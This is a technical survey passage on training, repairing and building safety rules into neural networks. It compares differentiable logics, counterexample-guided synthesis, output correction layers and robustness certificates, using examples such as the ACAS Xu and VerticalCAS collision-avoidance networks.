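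DL2's loss is zero wherever the rule holds, so it is flat around an input that safely obeys the rule. The attack then has no gradient to follow towards a violation further away.

A better choice of operations can't fix everything, because some desirable laws conflict. One would like "and" to have three properties:

- "P and P" has the same value as P (idempotence).
- Grouping doesn't matter, so "(P and Q) and R" equals "P and (Q and R)" (associativity).
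- Improving either part always improves the whole (shadow-lifting).

When a formula joins two clauses with "and", taking the larger of their losses is idempotent and associative, but the clause with the smaller loss then gets no gradient. DL2 adds the losses, which is not idempotent because repeating a clause doubles its loss. Averaging the losses is not associative.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. If ∘ were such an operation and a and b were different values, associativity and idempotence would give a ∘ (a ∘ b) = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b. Shadow-lifting means that changing either part alone always changes the result, so a ∘ b must equal b. The same argument from the other side shows that a ∘ b equals a, which contradicts a and b being different.

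Affeldt and colleagues checked many such properties with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, and found errors in the published literature.

### Training a drone controller on rules

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, combine differentiable logics with attacks that can search any box of inputs, rather than just a small ball around an example. They tested the combination on a controller for a gliding drone that should follow a straight descending line. The network has six inputs and one output, the position of the drone's centre of mass, and they trained it on four rules:

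- Far above the line, pitch down.
- Close to the line at a suitable angle, keep the output in a middle range.
- Just above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up.
- Close to the line, change the output at most 0.3 times as fast as the input.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a share of the controller's output range, and the share of test points where an attack failed to break the rule.

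| Rule | Error, ordinary | Error, DL2 | Attack failed, ordinary | Attack failed, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down | 3.0% | 5.5% | 34.4% | 98.4% |
| Middle range | 3.0% | 8.6% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Pitch up | 3.0% | 10.2% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Limited rate of change | 3.0% | 15.4% | 0% | 71.9% |

Training with the rules made the networks much more resistant to attack, but their error rose to between two and five times its previous level. On MNIST, the rules required that no output change by more than 0.05 when pixels change by up to 0.3. Training with DL2 raised the share of images that withstood the attack from 0.5% to 92.4% and lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 97.0%. Training with a fuzzy logic, which measures truth on a scale from 0 to 1, gave almost the same resistance but only 86.3% accuracy.

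None of these figures is a proof, because Flinkow and colleagues tested the rules only with random samples and attacks. Random samples are especially weak evidence, since even the ordinary MNIST network obeyed the rule on 85.6% of them. The drone percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so they may come from as few as 64 test points.

The boxes also limit which rules an engineer can write. In the drone's original specification, the allowed range of one coordinate depended on another coordinate, and a box cannot represent that dependence exactly.

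### Withstanding an attack and having a proof

The gap between resisting attacks and having a proof turns out to be very large. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, measured both for networks trained with several logics, including a new one of their own. Quantitative linear logic (QLL) uses the whole number line, with negative values for true and positive values for false:

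- "a ≤ b" becomes a − b,
- "P and Q" becomes (1/p) · ln(e^(pP) + e^(pQ)),
- "P or Q" becomes −(1/p) · ln(e^(−pP) + e^(−pQ)).

The number p is called the hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two values, and "or" approaches the smaller. Both operations are associative and shadow-lifting, so they can't be idempotent. However, the value of "P and P" exceeds that of P by only (ln 2)/p.

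In the aircraft example, strong right gets 56% of the gradient of QLL's "or" with p = 5, and weak right gets 34%. QLL's slopes for the four turns always add up to 1, however small the shortfalls are. DL2's slopes add up to 0.146 here and would shrink towards zero with the shortfalls.

However, the formula's value is −0.014, which counts as true even though every turn scores below "clear of conflict". A soft "or" of four terms can be up to (ln 4)/p below the smallest term, which is 0.28 for p = 5. At p = 20 the value is 0.094, close to the exact minimum of 0.1. The logic's soundness theorem covers only the limit of infinite p, and Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound connecting the training loss to the strict rule. Capucci and colleagues do prove an exact correspondence, but for a version of truth that comes in degrees, so an aviation authority that wants a yes or no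 still needs a verifier.

The experiments used five random seeds and gave the verifier, Marabou, 30 seconds per case. "Undecided" means Marabou ran out of time. In the remaining cases, it found a counterexample.

| Rule | Logic | Accuracy | Attack failed | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 0.1: correct class scores above a threshold | DL2 | 97.6% | 100% | 24.2% | 29.2% |
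| | QLL | 97.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Fashion photos, radius 0.1: never confuse clothing with footwear | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| | QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Dice, radius 4/255: predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces | DL2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| | QLL | 82.5% | 51.5% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| MNIST, radius 0.2: correct class scores highest | Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
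| | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| | QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The row for Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic, shows that an attack can overstate a network's safety. The attack failed on 94.7% of the images, but the verifier found counterexamples for 99.6% of the images it checked. The attack apparently uses the same logical loss as training, so a logic with poor gradients weakens the attack and makes networks trained with it look safer.

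The threshold rule helps explain QLL's advantage. It contains no "and" or "or", so QLL and DL2 differ here only in that DL2's loss stops at zero while QLL's can go below it. Allowing negative values raised the proved share from 24.2% to 93.4%, presumably because training kept widening the margin on images that already obeyed the rule. An older logic, STL, also allows negative values and gave the same result.

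The evidence for QLL's connectives is less consistent. On the dice, QLL's lead over STL (14.7% against 10.6%) is small compared with standard deviations of about 10 points. On MNIST at radius 0.2, QLL's proved share was 46.0% and STL's was zero, but QLL's result has a standard deviation of 23.2 points.

Certified training still looks much stronger for ordinary robustness. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified over 91% of MNIST images at the larger radius of 0.3, though they used different networks and verifiers.

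The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of logic. Casadio and colleagues trained one small network to limit how far its output moves when the input varies within a ball, and another to limit how fast the output moves as the input changes, a stricter rule. Marabou proved the distance limit for 65.8% of fashion images on the first network and 100% on the second. It couldn't prove the stricter rule for any image on either network.

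### Adding counterexamples to the data

A counterexample can also become training data. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, automated the whole cycle in 2024, using a method that computer scientists had developed for generating programs, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a network on the current data.
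2. Ask a solver for inputs that satisfy the precondition but whose outputs break the postcondition. If none exist, the property is proved and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, take up to 50 counterexamples. Keep each input, and replace its output with the nearest output that obeys the rule.
4. Sample 20 more points around each corrected pair, add those that obey the rule to the data, and start again with new random weights.

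One study used a dataset of people's ratings of how appropriate eight actions by a household robot would be in various scenes. One rule required mopping the floor to be the least appropriate action if a child was within 0.6 metres. About 2% of the examples had a child that close, and three quarters of those broke the rule, so the network was being trained to violate it.

Another rule compared two scenes, requiring that mopping within 0.6 metres of a person never score higher than mopping within 0.6 metres of an animal. The solver handled this using two copies of the network.

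All 30 runs, on networks with at most 100 hidden neurons, ended in a proof. The child rule took 16 to 65 rounds and 14 minutes to 2.5 hours. The person-and-animal rule sometimes took only two rounds, but one run took 136 rounds and 14 hours, and its test error rose from 0.060 to 0.161.

Zavatteri and colleagues conclude that the error changed little when they proved the child rule, ending between 0.061 and 0.067. But 17 of the 30 final networks had an error of 0.066 or 0.067 despite their very different shapes. This may mean that many had learned to give nearly the same ratings to every scene. Such a network could satisfy both rules while being useless to the robot. Comparing the results with the error of the best constant answer would show whether this happened.

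### Why the loop need not end

Each round corrects finitely many points, but the region contains infinitely many, so the loop of training and verifying may never end. Suppose a model outputs the same adjustable number w for every input, and the rule is that the output must be at least x for every x between 0 and 1. The smallest w that satisfies the rule is 1. Start at w = 0, and let the verifier return the counterexample halfway between w and 1. If training raises w just enough to correct each counterexample, w becomes 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and never reaches 1. If training overshoots by 0.01 each time, the loop ends after six rounds. If the verifier instead returned the worst violation, x = 1, the loop would end after one correction.

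Zavatteri and colleagues accept that their loop could run forever even when a solution exists, but argue from learning theory that it ends with high probability. This argument seems incomplete because learning theory normally guarantees a low error rate on random inputs, while the loop continues as long as any violation exists. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* treats termination for neural networks as an open question. It proves termination for some simpler models and disproves it in a more general setting, though common verifiers worked well in its experiments.

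### Repairing a finished network

Developers who already have a good network may prefer to change a few weights instead of retraining it. The simplest repair changes only the last layer. The hidden neurons then keep their values at every input, so the outputs depend linearly on the new weights. Correcting the outputs at a list of points therefore means solving a set of linear inequalities, and the smallest weight change that satisfies them is easy to find.

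In the radar network from the first section, the score for "ignore" minus the score for "report" is −0.5h₁ + 2h₂. This difference must be negative for every object covered by the rule. For each of two points, the table shows the smallest repair that brings the difference to zero at that point. A slightly larger repair would make it negative there.

| Input | Original | Repaired at v = 4, a = 1 | Repaired at v = 5, a = 0.5 |
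|---|---|---|---|
| v = 4, a = 1 | 3.75 | 0 | −1.2 |
| v = 5, a = 0.5 | 6.375 | 1.62 | 0 |
| v = 5, a = 3 (outside the rule) | 0.75 | −3.77 | −5.0 |

Repairing the network at v = 4, a = 1 leaves a violation at v = 5, a = 0.5, the hardest case in the region. Repairing it at that point removes every violation in the region. In general, the hidden values are linear on any piece of the region where no ReLU switches on or off. The worst case on each piece therefore lies at a corner, so correcting the network at every corner corrects it on the whole region. A deep network can have far too many pieces to correct every corner.

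Both repairs also change the answer at a = 3, where the rule doesn't apply, from "ignore" to "report". If "ignore" was right, the repairs have introduced a new mistake. Developers can't detect this kind of mistake by proving that the network satisfies the rule, so they have to retest the network on ordinary data or limit how far a repair may change its behaviour.

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) uses a solver to search directly for new weights while keeping the decision boundaries close to the original ones. The solver accepts a very wide range of logical specifications, but its task is harder than verification. It must find weights for which no bad input exists, whereas a verifier only looks for one bad input to a fixed network. The weights and the inputs are therefore both unknown, and the formula multiplies them together. The method handles up to a few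 hundred weights, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

### Hard-to-verify networks and properties without usable bounds

The strongest objection to training on points is that it does not tighten the bounds a verifier relies on. DL2 left more than a quarter of the cases undecided on three of the four rules in the table above, and CT-BaB's controllers were much faster to verify than those trained on counterexamples.

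Training on points is easiest to justify where no usable bound exists. The person-and-animal rule involves two scenes with 28 inputs each. Halving every input range once would produce 2⁵⁶ pieces, about 7 × 10¹⁶, so splitting every input is infeasible. The synthesis loop still produced networks that satisfy the rule, but their small size made the proof possible.

Bounds can still be used with logical formulas, and Flinkow and colleagues suggest combining their framework with certified training. The operations for "and" and "or" in DL2 and QLL never decrease when one of their inputs grows, so putting an upper bound on each comparison into the formula gives an upper bound on the whole loss. Rules with "or" are harder to prove this way. If weak left beats "clear of conflict" in one half of a region and strong right beats it in the other, the rule holds everywhere, but neither comparison holds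 across the whole region. The bound then can't prove the rule until the region is split into those halves.

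## Building the safety property into the network's output

ART, CT-BaB and the counterexample loop can all stop without a proof. The alternative is to give the network an output stage that cannot produce an output that breaks the safety rule. The rule then holds with random weights, after every training step and after any later retraining, so the network needs no verification. The network can also be any size, because the output stage needs only the input, the network's output and the rule. Mell and colleagues were considering systems that keep learning while they operate, where a proof about one set of weights no longer applies after the next update.

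### Safe predictors

Mell and colleagues combine several predictors, each with its own limits. With a single rule, "if x is in A, the output is in B", there are two. G₀ is unconstrained, and G₁ has a last step that maps whatever it computes into B. The output is a weighted average,

F(x) = s(x) · G₀(x) + (1 − s(x)) · G₁(x),

where the proximity function s is zero inside A and rises towards 1 outside it:

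s(x) = 1 − exp( −(d(x, A) / σ₁)^σ₂ ).

Here d(x, A) is the distance from x to A. The scale σ₁ determines how far outside A the rule has an effect, and the exponent σ₂ shapes the transition. Training can adjust both.

Suppose the rule is "if x is at least 2, then y is at most 1", the scale is 1, and the exponent is 2. The free predictor always outputs 3, and the constrained one always outputs 0.5.

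| x | Distance to A | Weight on the free prediction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.98 | 2.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The output satisfies the rule and changes smoothly, but it starts to fall well before x reaches 2, while an output of 3 is still allowed. With a scale of 0.1, nearly all of the fall would occur in the last 0.2 before the boundary, but the drop would be much steeper.

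When there are several rules, each combination that can apply together has its own predictor. The predictor's weight is the product of sᵢ for every rule i that it does not enforce and 1 − sᵢ for every rule that it enforces, divided by the sum of these products over all predictors. In one of Mell and colleagues' small examples, the output must lie between 0.7 and 1 in region A₁ and between 0.5 and 0.8 in region A₂, so the predictor for the overlap stays between 0.7 and 0.8.

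For an input inside A₁ but outside A₂, s₁ is zero, so the two predictors that don't enforce the first rule get no weight. If s₂ = 0.6, the predictor that enforces only the first rule gets a weight of 0.6, and the one that enforces both gets 0.4. If these two predictors output 0.95 and 0.75, the weighted average is 0.87, which the first rule allows.

The general proof follows the same steps. Inside Aᵢ, every predictor that ignores rule i has zero weight. All the others give outputs in Bᵢ, and because Bᵢ is convex, their weighted average is in Bᵢ too. The proof does not depend on the weights inside the predictors.

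The proof fails for property 3 of ACAS Xu, which requires at least one turn to score higher than "clear of conflict". Suppose one predictor scores "clear of conflict" at 0.5, weak left at 0.6 and everything else at 0, while another scores "clear of conflict" at 0.5, weak right at 0.6 and everything else at 0. Both outputs satisfy the property, but their average violates it, because weak left and weak right each score 0.3 while "clear of conflict" still scores 0.5.

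This failure can also occur outside safe predictors. Leino and colleagues explain that when the sensors leave the aircraft's state uncertain, ACAS Xu averages the scores over the possible states before it picks an advisory. A network could therefore obey property 3 in each state and still lead the system to advise "clear of conflict".

### Collision avoidance with VerticalCAS

Mell and colleagues tested safe predictors on VerticalCAS, a simplified model of the collision-avoidance system for manned aircraft. VerticalCAS chooses among nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The rule, called safeability, forbids any advisory after which no later advisory could prevent a near collision. Julian and co-authors had trained networks for this task in 2019 and found thousands of counterexamples. They suggested that building a network guaranteed to obey the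 rule was still an open problem.

Safeability concerns the future, but engineers can compute in advance the region of states in which each advisory is unsafe. The rule then has the usual form, that the advisory must not have the highest score inside that region. The set of outputs that satisfy this rule is not convex, so Mell and colleagues enforced a stricter rule, that the unsafe advisory must have the lowest score. Each constrained predictor overwrites that advisory's score with the lowest score minus 0.0001.

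| Previous advisory | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, safe | Violations, ordinary | Violations, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 96.87% | 96.69% | 0.22% | 0% |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 93.89% | 94.78% | 0.20% | 0% |

The guarantee did not clearly reduce accuracy, but this was an easy test because the ordinary networks broke the rule on only about one input in 500. The safe networks were also larger, with 2,880 nodes instead of 270, because they had 30 constrained predictors that shared four layers and each had two more of its own. The extra capacity may explain the 0.9-point gain in the second row, and both rows come from a single random split of the data.

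Nine rules could have required 2⁹ = 512 predictors, but most combinations of unsafe regions never overlap. In the worst case, the number of predictors doubles with every rule, so 30 rules whose regions all overlapped would need more than a billion.

### Self-correcting networks

Leino and colleagues reassign the network's scores among the classes without changing their values. Their rules are comparisons such as "weak left scores higher than clear of conflict", joined in any combination of "and" and "or". Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have this form, while property 1 compares a score with a fixed threshold.

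They add a final layer to a finished network, which does the following for each input:

1. Check which preconditions hold. If the scores already satisfy the matching postconditions, return them unchanged.
2. Otherwise, write the postconditions as a list of alternatives, each of which is a set of comparisons that must all hold. Put first the alternatives that let the network's top class stay on top.
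3. Take the first alternative that has no circular demands, such as A above B and B above A.
4. Rank the classes in an order that meets the alternative, and hand out the original scores in that order.

The worked example uses property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. In this example, the layer has selected the alternative in which "clear of conflict" scores higher than "weak right".

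| Advisory | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| Strong right | 500 | 500 |

Weak left still ranks first, so the aircraft gets the same advisory as before. The change is larger than necessary, because swapping the two lowest scores would have been enough.

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the network's top class whenever the rules allow a ranking with that class on top. So if the rules never forbid the correct answer, the layer never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If two rules contradict each other at some input, no ranking satisfies both, so the layer abstains.

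They compared their method with ART, which trains until a bound on the violation reaches zero:

| Task | ART: guaranteed | ART: accuracy | Self-correcting: guaranteed | Self-correcting: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 unsafe networks | 36 of 36 | 94.4% | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu, 9 safe networks | 9 of 9 | 94.3% | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Collision Detection | 481 of 500 properties | 96.8% | 500 of 500 properties | 99.9% |

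The ACAS Xu accuracies of 100% mean very little. As in ART's own tests, the labels are the original networks' answers, so any method that doesn't change those answers automatically scores 100%. Correcting violations of property 2, which make up nearly all the known violations, never requires changing the top advisory. Correcting a violation of property 8 could have required a change, but none of the test points violated it.

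The comparison also seems to understate ART's accuracy. The figures of 94.4% and 94.3% match Lin and colleagues' results for ART without splitting. With splitting, ART was about 96% accurate, so the gap is probably about four points rather than nearly six. Collision Detection is better evidence for self-correction, because there self-correction guaranteed the 19 properties that ART could not prove and lost no accuracy.

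The layer's running time does not depend on the size of the network. It added 0.26 milliseconds per input on ACAS Xu. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it added 0.77 milliseconds to a network with about a million parameters and 0.82 to one with 24 million. These delays are small, but they made the smaller image network roughly 12 times slower and the larger one roughly 6 times slower.

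The CIFAR-100 rule required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same broader category, such as "fish". The original network broke this rule on about 98% of inputs, so training a network to obey it would probably have been hard. With the layer, the network never broke the rule, and its accuracy was unchanged.

The search through the alternatives can become slow. If ten rules apply at once and each offers four alternatives, there are about a million combinations. But in tests with random rules, adding more rules barely slowed the search, because the layer usually found a workable alternative early.

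### Projection layers

A ranking is not enough when the outputs are physical quantities such as forces or steering angles. A projection layer instead moves a forbidden output to an allowed point nearby. For a single linear rule a · y ≤ b, the nearest allowed point has a simple formula:

y − a · max(0, a · y − b) / |a|².

The vector a and the number b may depend on the input. In an example from *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024), the first output at a certain input must be at least as large as the second. The layer changes the output (3, 5) to (4, 4) and leaves any allowed output unchanged. *PoSafeNet* (2026) uses the same formula as a building block for safe control.

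Several rules at once are harder, because moving an output to satisfy one rule may break another. HardNet handles rules of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where each row of the matrix A is one rule. It returns

y + A⁺ ( max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u) ), with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Multiplying this by A shows that any quantity in Ay outside its limits moves exactly to the nearest limit, while the others stay unchanged, because AA⁺ is the identity matrix.

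HardNet does not always return the allowed point nearest to the network's original output. Suppose the rules are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the original output is (2, −2), which breaks only the first rule. HardNet returns (1, −1), which keeps the sum at zero, although (1, −2) is also allowed and is closer.

Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate every continuous function, networks with the layer can approximate every continuous function that obeys the rules. This holds because an output close to an allowed target can break the rules only slightly, so it needs only a small correction.

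As with the approximation theorem for interval bounds, this doesn't show that training will find the right weights. The projection sends both (3, 5) and (2, 6) to (4, 4), so they get the same training loss, even though (3, 5) is closer to being allowed. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that convergence is less well understood when the layer changes the output a lot.

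HardNet's formula also requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so A cannot have more rows than the network has outputs. The rules y₁ ≤ 1, y₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 fail this requirement because the third row is the sum of the first two. Applying the formula anyway, with a generalised inverse for A⁺, moves (3, 3) to (2/3, 2/3), which breaks the third rule because the outputs sum to 4/3.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by trying subsets of the rules. For each subset, it computes the point where those rules hold with equality and discards that point if it breaks any other rule. It then returns the closest of the remaining points. For (3, 3), the remaining candidates are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layer returns (0.5, 0.5). A second network can also shift the candidates along the boundary, so the layer can be trained to return a more useful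 point than the closest one.

The number of subsets grows quickly, reaching 21,699 with 20 rules on five outputs. The follow-up *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) keeps only the largest subsets, which would still leave 15,504.

Curved sets usually require an iterative solver, and some of these solvers satisfy the rule only approximately if they stop early. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for ellipsoids by using an iteration that produces an allowed point at every step. Stopping early then affects only how close the result is to the allowed point nearest the network's original output. The paper's controller and safety layer together fit into about 36 kibibytes of a microcontroller's flash memory.

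### Allowed sets in several pieces

Projection is harder when the allowed set is a union of separate pieces, such as "pass the obstacle on the left or on the right". *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) trains a classifier to predict the distance from the proposed output to each piece. The layer then projects the output onto the piece with the smallest predicted distance. Whatever the classifier predicts, the layer leaves an output alone if it is already in some piece, and never picks a piece that is empty at the current input. The final output is therefore always allowed, even if the classifier is inaccurate, as long as at least one piece is not empty.

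Property 3 has an allowed set of this kind, with one piece for each turn that could beat "clear of conflict". The table shows the results of applying three of this section's methods to the scores used earlier to illustrate logical losses. The self-correcting layer's result is for the case where it selects the alternative "strong right above clear of conflict".

| Advisory | Network's score | Safe predictor | Self-correcting layer | Projection onto the nearest piece |
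|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0.9 | 0.0999 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Weak left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weak right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Strong left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strong right | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The projection changes the scores the least, but it ends exactly on the boundary, so an engineer would have to add a small margin to avoid a tie. If a bad classifier had chosen strong left instead, "clear of conflict" and strong left would both have moved to 0.5. Strong right would then have had the highest score, and the output would still have been allowed.

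Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a much simpler system, a mass pushed along a line. The controller has to keep the position and velocity inside a safe region made of two polyhedra. This rule constrains the next state, but the network outputs a force. Because the equations of motion are linear or piecewise linear, one can work backwards from the safe region to the forces that keep the state inside it, and these forces also form a union of polyhedra.

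The controller also had to imitate a given control law as closely as possible. Ordinary training produced a controller with an error of 0.000008, but it broke the safety rule at many states. An earlier method by the same two authors, which repairs an unsafe network by further training, made the controller safe but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet was safe from the start and had an error of 0.3. Some of this error is unavoidable because the control law itself leaves the safe region.

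In a second experiment, another neural network described the safe region, and the allowed set had thousands of pieces. The guarantee then depended on whether that description was correct. Chung and Kousik started 3,000 simulated runs from inside the region. When a verifier had confirmed that a safe force existed at every state in the region, no run broke the safety constraint. With an unverified description, about 20 runs broke it, and in about five the layer reached a state where it had no allowed force to output.

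A built-in layer therefore doesn't always remove the need for verification. The controller needed no verification, but the network that described the safe region still needed the kind of repair loop described in the previous section. Chung and Kousik improved that loop by checking each suspected counterexample exactly before training on it. Their version produced a safe region about three times as large as the older procedure did, and took 113 rounds instead of 444. They acknowledge that the checks and the sampling scale poorly to systems with more variables, and that the projection is slow.

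### Run-time shields

A run-time shield uses the same idea outside the network. A separate program checks each proposed action and replaces it with a backup if the original would lead to an unsafe state. Leino and colleagues point out that a shield, unlike their own layer, needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. In VerticalCAS and ShardNet, engineers used such a model beforehand to work out which outputs to allow.

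Min and Azizan object that shields separate learning from enforcement and often reduce performance, because the network cannot learn to work with the corrections. This seems plausible for large corrections, but the evidence is mixed. Leino and colleagues found no clear advantage in training a network together with its correction layer rather than adding the layer afterwards.

### Preconditions, allowed sets and useless answers

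All of these layers must check whether the rule applies to each input. This is easy for property 3, which requires comparing five measurements with fixed limits. For a rule such as "if there is a child in the picture, brake", the layer would need a second network to find the child, and the guarantee would not cover that network's mistakes. Sensor errors cause a similar problem. If the intruder is 1,790 feet away but the radar measures 1,810, the layer will not apply property 3, whose region ends at 1,800.

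The set of allowed outputs must also be simple enough to compute with and must not be empty. Mell and colleagues' map of VerticalCAS includes states in which every advisory is unsafe, so no output layer can produce a safe one there.

An output can satisfy the safety property and still be a bad choice. Property 3 permits all four turns, including a turn towards a third aircraft. When a correction layer rejects "clear of conflict", the quality of the replacement depends on the network's scores for the turns. An untrained network with such a layer would never violate the property, but it would be useless for flying. Zero violations therefore show only that the layer works as designed. The network's usefulness depends on its accuracy, especially on inputs where the layer overrides its first choice.

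### Why robustness does not fit

A correction layer can enforce robustness around a fixed list of points, as in Collision Detection, by checking whether the input lies in one of the balls around them. This amounts to a stored table of answers, and it doesn't protect any input outside the balls.

A new input has no stored answer, so the rule has to compare the network's outputs on two inputs, but the layer receives only one output at a time. Suppose a network outputs 0 for every negative x and 1 for every other x. Each output is acceptable on its own, and the jump appears only when the outputs at −0.001 and 0.001 are compared. A set of allowed values for a single output cannot rule out this jump if it includes both 0 and 1.

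Correction layers can create abrupt jumps in a network's output. The self-correcting layer applies property 3 in full at 1,800 feet and not at all at 1,801, so two almost identical encounters may get different advisories. A safe predictor's output changes gradually near the boundary, but if the scale is small, the change is nearly as abrupt.

A projection can enforce a condition on two runs if it works on both together. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) adapts HardNet in this way for programs that estimate a system's state from its sensors. The condition makes any two estimates approach each other over time, up to an error that depends on the disturbances. A classifier in use, however, receives one input at a time, so it has no second run to compare it with. Designers instead build in robustness by limiting how far apart every layer can move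 two inputs, as in the Lipschitz networks described earlier.

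## What each guarantee protects and what it costs in accuracy

A robustness certificate for a photograph and a safety proof for an aircraft controller are both theorems, but they cover different inputs and depend on different conditions.

| Approach | What it certifies | For which inputs | Proof | When it holds | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | The class stays the same | A ball around each input checked | Deterministic | For fixed weights, if the interval check succeeds | About two passes per certificate |
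| Mixed losses with a complete verifier | The class stays the same | A ball around each input checked | Deterministic | For fixed weights, if the verifier finishes | Up to 1,000 seconds per certificate |
| Randomized smoothing | The class stays the same | A ball around each input checked | Correct with 99.9% probability | For fixed weights, if enough noisy copies agree | About 100,000 passes per certificate |
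| Lipschitz networks | The class stays the same, and scores change at a limited rate | A ball around each input checked; for the rate, all inputs | Deterministic | For fixed weights, if the margin is large enough | One pass per certificate |
| ART and CT-BaB | A written rule | The rule's whole region | Deterministic | For fixed weights, if the proof succeeds | None |
| Counterexample training with a verifier | A written rule, which may compare two runs | The rule's whole region | Deterministic | For fixed weights, if the proof succeeds | None |
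| Output layers | A written rule about one output | The rule's whole region | Deterministic | Always, whatever the weights | Under a millisecond for self-correction, more for some projections |

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that comparisons across these families are rare. The verification competition VNN-COMP, for instance, covers only methods that propagate bounds.

### The dispute over robustness certificates

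Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that today's certificates may amount to "security theater". One of their objections is that real attackers need not stay inside a small ball and can, for example, rotate or shift the image. If a black-and-white picture contains a vertical edge 20 pixels tall, shifting the picture sideways by one pixel turns 20 black pixels white. This moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 4.5 and changes each of those pixels by the full pixel range. The MNIST certificates described earlier reach a Euclidean distance of 1.58 or a largest pixel change of 0.3, so they don't cover a shift that most people would never notice.

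A certificate's protection also depends on the norm it uses. A Euclidean certificate guarantees little against small changes to every pixel. Similarly, a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value covers a Euclidean distance of only 8/255, because an attacker could make the whole change to one value. The protection that remains when an attacker switches norms can therefore be very small. Cullen and colleagues go too far in writing that such an attacker can negate any certificate, since their own theorem gives the radius that carries over.

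Another objection is that certified accuracy is measured on a set of test images. If new images come from the same source, their certified accuracy should be close to the measured figure, since 65% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The figure may not hold for images from a different camera or country, and Cullen and colleagues point out that the standard datasets aren't very diverse. A system can also certify each new input as it arrives if the method is fast enough, but the correct label is unknown, so the certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

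Cullen and colleagues stress that a stable answer can be wrong, and that real networks quite often get certificates for wrong answers. One can calculate how often this happens from the results Murray reports for Lipschitz networks, by subtracting the share of test points that are both certified and correct from the share that are certified.

| Task | Certified | Certified and correct | Certified but wrong |
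|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, radius 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.141 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 10.2% |
| HIGGS (particle physics, two classes), radius 0.1 | 82.9% | 62.7% | 20.2% |

About a quarter of the certified predictions on HIGGS are wrong. Certified accuracy excludes these, but a user who sees only the certificate can't tell which predictions are wrong.

Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input, because adversarial examples can have certificates too. They conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. This seems too pessimistic when we know how far the attacker can move an input. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the system receives an input with a certified radius of at least 0.3. The original input lies within 0.3 of the received one, so the classifier gives both the same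 class, and any tampering hasn't changed the answer.

For example, suppose the original input is at 0.8 on a line and the class boundary is at 1. An attacker who moves the input to 1.1 changes the class, but the new input is only 0.1 from the boundary and can't get a certificate of 0.3. To get one, the attacker would have to move the input to 1.3, which is 0.5 from the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the class stays constant against an attacker with a known limit. They still object that the original answer may have been wrong and that real attackers don't have to respect the limit.

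They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing which nearby inputs are not worth trying, and they recommend sharing certificates only with trusted users. This restriction helps only if the weights are also secret, since anyone with the weights can compute the certificates.

Cullen and colleagues discuss two replies from defenders of certification. The first is that partial protection still improves security. Cullen and colleagues agree, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. The second is that certification methods are research tools for technical users, and that ease of use can come later. Cullen and colleagues answer that managers without technical training may rely on the certificates and overestimate them.

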